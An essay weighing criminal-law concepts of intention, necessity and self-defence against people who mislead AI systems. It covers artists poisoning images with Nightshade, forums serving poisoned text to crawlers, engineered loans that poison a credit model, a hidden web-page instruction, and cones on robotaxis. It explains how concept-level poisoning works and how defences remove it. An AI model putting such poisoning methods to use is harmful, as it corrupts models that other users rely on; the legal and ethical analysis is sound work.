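In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff separates the results a person intends from the wider group of results she brings about intentionally. She intends a result if her action fails without it. She can also bring about a side effect intentionally if she foresees it and goes ahead, even though she would be just as happy without it. Duff describes a surgeon whose operation is a patient's only chance but will probably kill him. If he dies, she has not killed him intentionally, because his death means her attempt to save him has failed.

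Duff sets out one view that at least some offences with an ulterior intent should require the offender to intend the result. People who judge actions only by their consequences will see no point in this, since the result does the same damage whether it is intended or a side effect.

The test is useful for adversarial inputs. Suppose Ines, an illustrator, posts pictures she has altered so that an image generator trained on them will learn something false. If an AI company notices and leaves her pictures out of its training data, she has what she wanted. Now suppose a rival company posts similar pictures to ruin the first company's model. If the first company leaves them out, the rival has wasted its money. Both wanted to mislead any model trained on the pictures, but only the rival needed to damage a model to achieve its goal.

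The test doesn't always favour the protester. A campaigner who wants face recognition to become so unreliable that the police give it up needs the damage, though his cause may still be good. The law mostly leaves motive to prosecutors deciding whether to charge, to defences such as necessity, and to sentencing. In a 2006 House of Lords case about people who had broken into an airbase to hinder the Iraq war, Lord Hoffmann described a kind of bargain in which protesters act with restraint and accept the penalty, and courts still convict them but take their conscience into account when sentencing.

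### The argument for misleading machines

Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. Albert and colleagues object that this hides who the attackers are. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to make machine learning "incapable of being deceived", without specifying by whom. The people a system watches or scores seldom have a say in whether anyone uses it. People who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from pictures on the internet, had to send it a picture of their government ID.

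The paper gives examples of attacks that could do good. Someone might use one to find out whether her photograph was in a face recognition database, and so whether she has grounds to sue. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software doesn't detect the faces. If a lender won't explain its credit model, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or sex.

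Albert and colleagues are less hopeful about where this leads. In their scenario, dissidents wear masks, so the state buys software that can recognise partly covered faces. The dissidents switch to patterned clothing, and the state hardens its software against the patterns and eventually identifies people by how they walk. Albert and colleagues conclude that companies should refuse to harden systems for governments that would use them this way. The scenario could also suggest, more pessimistically, that the dissidents should expect to lose.

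Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum's book *Obfuscation* (2015) defends adding misleading or confusing information so that the true information is harder to use. They present it as a tool for people who can't refuse to be observed and can't find out what happens to their data. Nissenbaum helped create AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every ad so that advertisers can't tell which ones interest the user.

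*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to people who have never used the system that harms them. Leonia, a small New Jersey town near a bridge to New York, filled with rush-hour traffic because the navigation app Waze sent drivers through it. The town temporarily closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town should slow down, with measures such as speed bumps or lower speed limits, to make the route unattractive. In their model, Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia once highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can make some streets take up to 75% longer to drive, Waze doesn't do so until highway traffic slows to 19 mph.

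They also list a method in which fake devices report a traffic jam that doesn't exist. The residents who would use it want the same quiet streets, so neither intent nor ulterior intent distinguishes it from installing speed bumps. But speed bumps do slow the streets, so Waze's estimate is correct, while the fake devices give Waze false data.

Their second experiment simulated data poisoning in which nobody lies. A bank's model learned from 800 past loans and wrongly rejected some applicants who had little money in their accounts. Volunteers with suitable backgrounds then took out carefully chosen loans and repaid them, and the bank retrained its model on the results. Ten such loans reduced the number of wrongly rejected applicants in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers' loans were mixed in. A rule that simply banned data poisoning could make it a crime to take out and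 repay these loans.

### Free riders, bystanders and insurance claims

An AdNauseam user still reads websites that advertising pays for, and relies on other readers to make that advertising worth buying. Brunton and Nissenbaum take this problem seriously, and their answer depends on whether the tool is available to everyone and whether people who don't use it end up worse off. This seems reasonable for a free browser extension, but websites would still lose money if everyone installed it.

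The harm to bystanders is harder to answer, as Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge. Leonia's speed bumps would probably send the cars through another town. The poisoned credit model also approved more people who couldn't repay, so the bank lost money and might have responded in ways that hurt other borrowers. The researchers add that if several groups try to manipulate the same system, those with the most knowledge and resources are likely to win, and they are seldom the people who most need protection.

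People may disagree about whether an act is resistance. Kulynych and colleagues include in their table of protective technologies doctors who change the codes on claims to get higher payments from insurers, and people who spoof a fitness tracker to get insurance benefits. They present these as responses to expensive treatment and to surveillance. An insurer would call both fraud, and under the statutes discussed earlier it would often be right. The founder who doctored stop signs could also claim that he was exposing an unsafe car. A court can't settle such cases by asking whether the defendant belongs to a deserving group, because any defendant could claim to.

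### Artists who poison their pictures

Ines altered her pictures with Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago. People downloaded it more than 250,000 times in five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Nightshade changes a picture of a cat so that people still see a cat but a model detects the features of a dog, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. The caption is still "cat", so a model that learns from enough of these pairs will draw a dog when somebody asks for a cat.

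*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to poison such a model by attacking one concept at a time. Poisoning used to look impossible because attacks typically needed to control nearly 20% of the training data, and the models learn from billions of images. But only a small share of those images relate to any one concept. In the researchers' experiments, about 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a concept, a number that twenty artists could supply with five pictures each. The damage also spread to related concepts. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives the example of a poisoned picture of a Ferrari, which can affect other makes of car and even the word "vehicle". When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts, the whole model got worse for every user.

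According to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the developers say they want to make unlicensed training so costly that buying licences becomes a real alternative, not to break models. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, compares it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. But the threat only works if companies believe the tool can damage their models, so some model probably has to be damaged first. Ines may not need that damage in her own case, though the strategy as a whole comes closer to needing it.

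People with other aims can use the same program. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) raises the possibility of steering requests for "luxury cars" towards one brand, and a developer concedes that misuse is possible. A carmaker that did this would be using someone else's product to advertise.

So far the companies seem to have the better tools. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an ordinary AI tool removed the protection of Glaze, a related program that hides an artist's style. An updated version of Glaze did no better. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on examples of poisoned pictures to recognise the poison and subtract it. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms. Artists had by then downloaded Glaze and Nightshade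 almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. An attacker may not need a special system. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) got good results with general-purpose models against another protection program, Mist.

A harm rule would therefore seldom apply to Ines, because a careful company can avoid the harm. If the company discards her pictures, she gets what she wanted. If it cleans them and trains on them anyway, it would struggle to claim that it thought she didn't object.

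### Pages that only a crawler reads

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages it wants crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, nearly 1% of all the traffic it processed. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) discusses Cloudflare's response, which was to send unwanted crawlers to decoy pages. These pages are unrelated to the site but contain real scientific facts, so that models trained on them won't learn falsehoods. Nobody has shown how well that precaution works. Other developers trap crawlers in an endless maze of pages, which Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era* calls "tarpitting".

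Some site owners would rather do damage. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plugin for online forums that serves poisoned text through links human visitors can't see. Logged-in members don't get the links, and robots.txt tells crawlers to stay away from the pages behind them, so a crawler that follows instructions never reaches the poison. By default the text comes from a project called RNSAFFN, whose organisers have said openly that they want to damage AI systems. The owner of a forum about old radios may install the plugin only because crawlers keep slowing down his server, but he is still distributing text that other people wrote to do harm.

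False text can also reach people quickly. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake article that ranked technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. That is too soon for the article to have entered a model's training, so the chatbots had presumably found it by searching the web. The false ranking was harmless, but a false dose for a heart drug could injure someone. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) is broadly sympathetic to the poisoners but admits that people trust AI too much, and that bad data may therefore add to the harms it was supposed to resist.

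### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis. A car with a cone on it stopped until someone took the cone off. The activists looked for cars with nobody inside, and posted videos showing others how to place the cones. They complained that the taxis, run by Waymo and Cruise, blocked buses and fire engines and that the city had no power to refuse them. Waymo called the protest vandalism. That August California's regulators voted to let both companies carry paying passengers around the clock. In October a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road after another car had knocked her into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits.

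A cone probably does not mislead the car, since there really is something on the bonnet and stopping is a sensible response. An earlier artwork by James Bridle, which Kulynych and colleagues include as ground markings that trap autonomous cars, is closer to deception. It surrounds a car with lines of salt that imitate road markings drivers may cross to get in but not to get out. Dealing with the cone does not require a law about adversarial inputs. California already has an offence of tampering with a vehicle, and in England section 22A of the Road Traffic Act would apply if the danger was obvious.

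### Four places to draw the line

If purpose doesn't settle these cases, something about the act might. The table compares them with the makeup and the stop sign.

| | Alters only the person's own face, work or property? | Only withholds information? | Puts other people at risk? | Did the operator have a right to what it sought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup worn for privacy | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on privacy law |
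| Doctored stop sign | No | Partly, since it hides an order to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned artwork | Yes | No | Rarely | Disputed |
| Decoy pages of true facts | Yes | Mostly | Hardly ever | Disputed |
| False text for crawlers | Yes | No | Depends on the text | Disputed |
| Cone on an empty robotaxi | No | No | If it blocks the road | Yes, the state let it drive there |

People should generally be free to change what belongs to them, which explains why Ines has a better case than someone who slips poisoned pictures into a museum's online archive. But Felix hid his instruction on his own web page, and the misleading poster stood in its owner's garden. Property law has never given owners complete freedom over how they use their property. English law, for example, has long restricted landowners who set spring guns for trespassers, even though trespassers have no right to be there.

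Withholding information from an AI system can be more dangerous than triggering an action. Most people would find Glaze easier to defend than Nightshade, because Glaze hides something about Ines's style while Nightshade teaches the model a falsehood. But a pattern that hides a stop sign from a car's detector also only withholds information, and it is far more dangerous than a cone that makes the car stop. The system's response to the missing information matters more than whether the technique withholds information or triggers an action. A camera that can't identify Leila does nothing, while a car that can't detect a stop sign drives into the junction.

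Risk to third parties separates the dangerous cases better than either of these. It also lets the law treat the same tactic differently in different places. A cone on an empty taxi in a quiet side street is a nuisance, but outside a fire station it could lead to a death. Likewise, false text about heart drugs is more dangerous than false text about hot dogs. But because this test measures only danger, it doesn't cover the carmaker that steers "luxury cars" to its own brand or the doctor with the inflated claims.

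The test closest to the resisters' own moral argument is whether the operator had a right to the information or obedience it wanted. Ines doesn't think she is sabotaging anyone's property, because in her view the company had no right to take hers. But it may be unclear who is right. According to Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026), website owners sue scrapers for copyright infringement, breach of contract and even computer crime, and the result can depend on how the scraper collected the data, what kind of data it was and why the scraper wanted it. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training of a model on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Ines has no easy way to find out how a company got her pictures.

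English theft law deals with this kind of uncertainty. A person who takes something is not dishonest if he believes he has a legal right to it, even if he is wrong. A purpose rule for misleading AI could include the same protection. It would cover Ines if she honestly believed the company had no right to train on her work, and the court wouldn't have to settle the copyright question first. The doctor would find it harder to claim that belief, because he signed the forms. The protection should not cover anyone who puts lives at risk, such as someone who blinds a robotaxi because he sincerely believes it has no right to use his street.

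The activists with the cones have a weak case on this question because the state had given the taxis permission to be there. They thought the state was wrong to give it, which is a political objection rather than a claim of right.

### How would anyone prove it?

People who mislead AI systems seldom write down why, and those who do may not be truthful. Courts infer intent from what people did. Since 1967, a statute has required English courts to consider all the evidence and not to assume that a defendant intended a result just because it was the natural and probable consequence of the act.

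One sign of intent is who can run into the trap. A forum owner who puts the poison behind a robots.txt warning has tried to spare crawlers that obey it. If he removed the warning and advertised the pages as a free source of medical text, it would be hard to believe that he only wanted to be left alone.

The picture itself is also evidence of intent. Ines drew hers for people to look at and would have posted it anyway, whereas the rival company might generate thousands of pictures that no human is meant to see, with captions chosen to attract a scraper. Asking for money may also reveal a good deal about intent. If Ines offers to sell clean copies of her own work, she is licensing it. But poisoning thousands of old photographs that anyone is free to use, then charging AI companies for a list of them, looks much more like extortion.

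Precautions are more ambiguous. Duff discusses a terrorist who plants a bomb and then telephones a warning. She would rather nobody died but plants the bomb anyway, and Duff thinks that whether she kills intentionally depends partly on how adequate the warning was. The activists deserve more credit for choosing empty cars, because that removes the risk to passengers instead of just reducing it, but it doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind the car. A prosecutor would want to know whether they stayed to watch and took the cone off when somebody needed to get past.

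### Necessity, self-defence and civil disobedience

Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* (2024) presents Glaze and Nightshade as self-defence. Duff describes self-defence as a justification, in which the defendant admits she deliberately wounded someone but claims this was permissible because it was the only way to ward off that person's serious attack. Such a legal plea would be hard to make for Glaze and Nightshade, because copying a picture is not a physical attack on anyone.

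Ines could base a defence on "the only way". OpenAI's opt-out form for artists applied only to future datasets, and Nightshade's developers complain, in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), that nobody can verify or enforce such opt-outs. The law also allows people to use reasonable force to protect property. But these defences justify acting against the wrongdoer, and a poisoned model gives bad pictures to customers who have taken nothing from her. Glaze fits these defences better because it mainly interferes with copying her style.

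Necessity covers a wider range of emergencies. Duff's examples include a driver who speeds to get a critically injured passenger to hospital. The Model Penal Code has a similar defence for someone who does a lesser harm to avoid a greater one. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it driving over their hoses. A passer-by who had stopped the car with a traffic cone would have had a strong necessity defence.

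The necessity defence is much weaker for a campaign. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused it to protesters who had disrupted a tax office to oppose American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled out the defence for anyone who breaks one law to protest against something else, partly because such people can always lobby Congress. This rule seems too broad for people whose representatives never listen. But it applies easily to Safe Street Rebel, because the regulators were about to vote and were taking public comments.

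Duff separates justifications from excuses, which admit that the act was wrong but deny that the person should take the full blame. He gives the example of an impoverished mother who steals clothes for her children. If somebody threatened Leila's family to make her poison a hospital's data, she would need an excuse. She shouldn't need one for wearing a scarf, and a law that requires one probably forbids too much.

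Civil disobedience is not a defence. Stuff quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it a way to keep a constitutional system stable, though "by definition an illegal one". Rawls also expected people who practise it to act openly, which is awkward for data poisoning. Ines can announce that she uses Nightshade, but if she marks every poisoned picture, a company can skip them. That would suit her, but not a campaigner who wants the models to fail, because he needs the company not to notice.

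Stuff compares the poisoners to workers who have sabotaged their employers, including hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. The comparison is apt, but the staff were targeting their employer, and the guests ended up with salt in their coffee.
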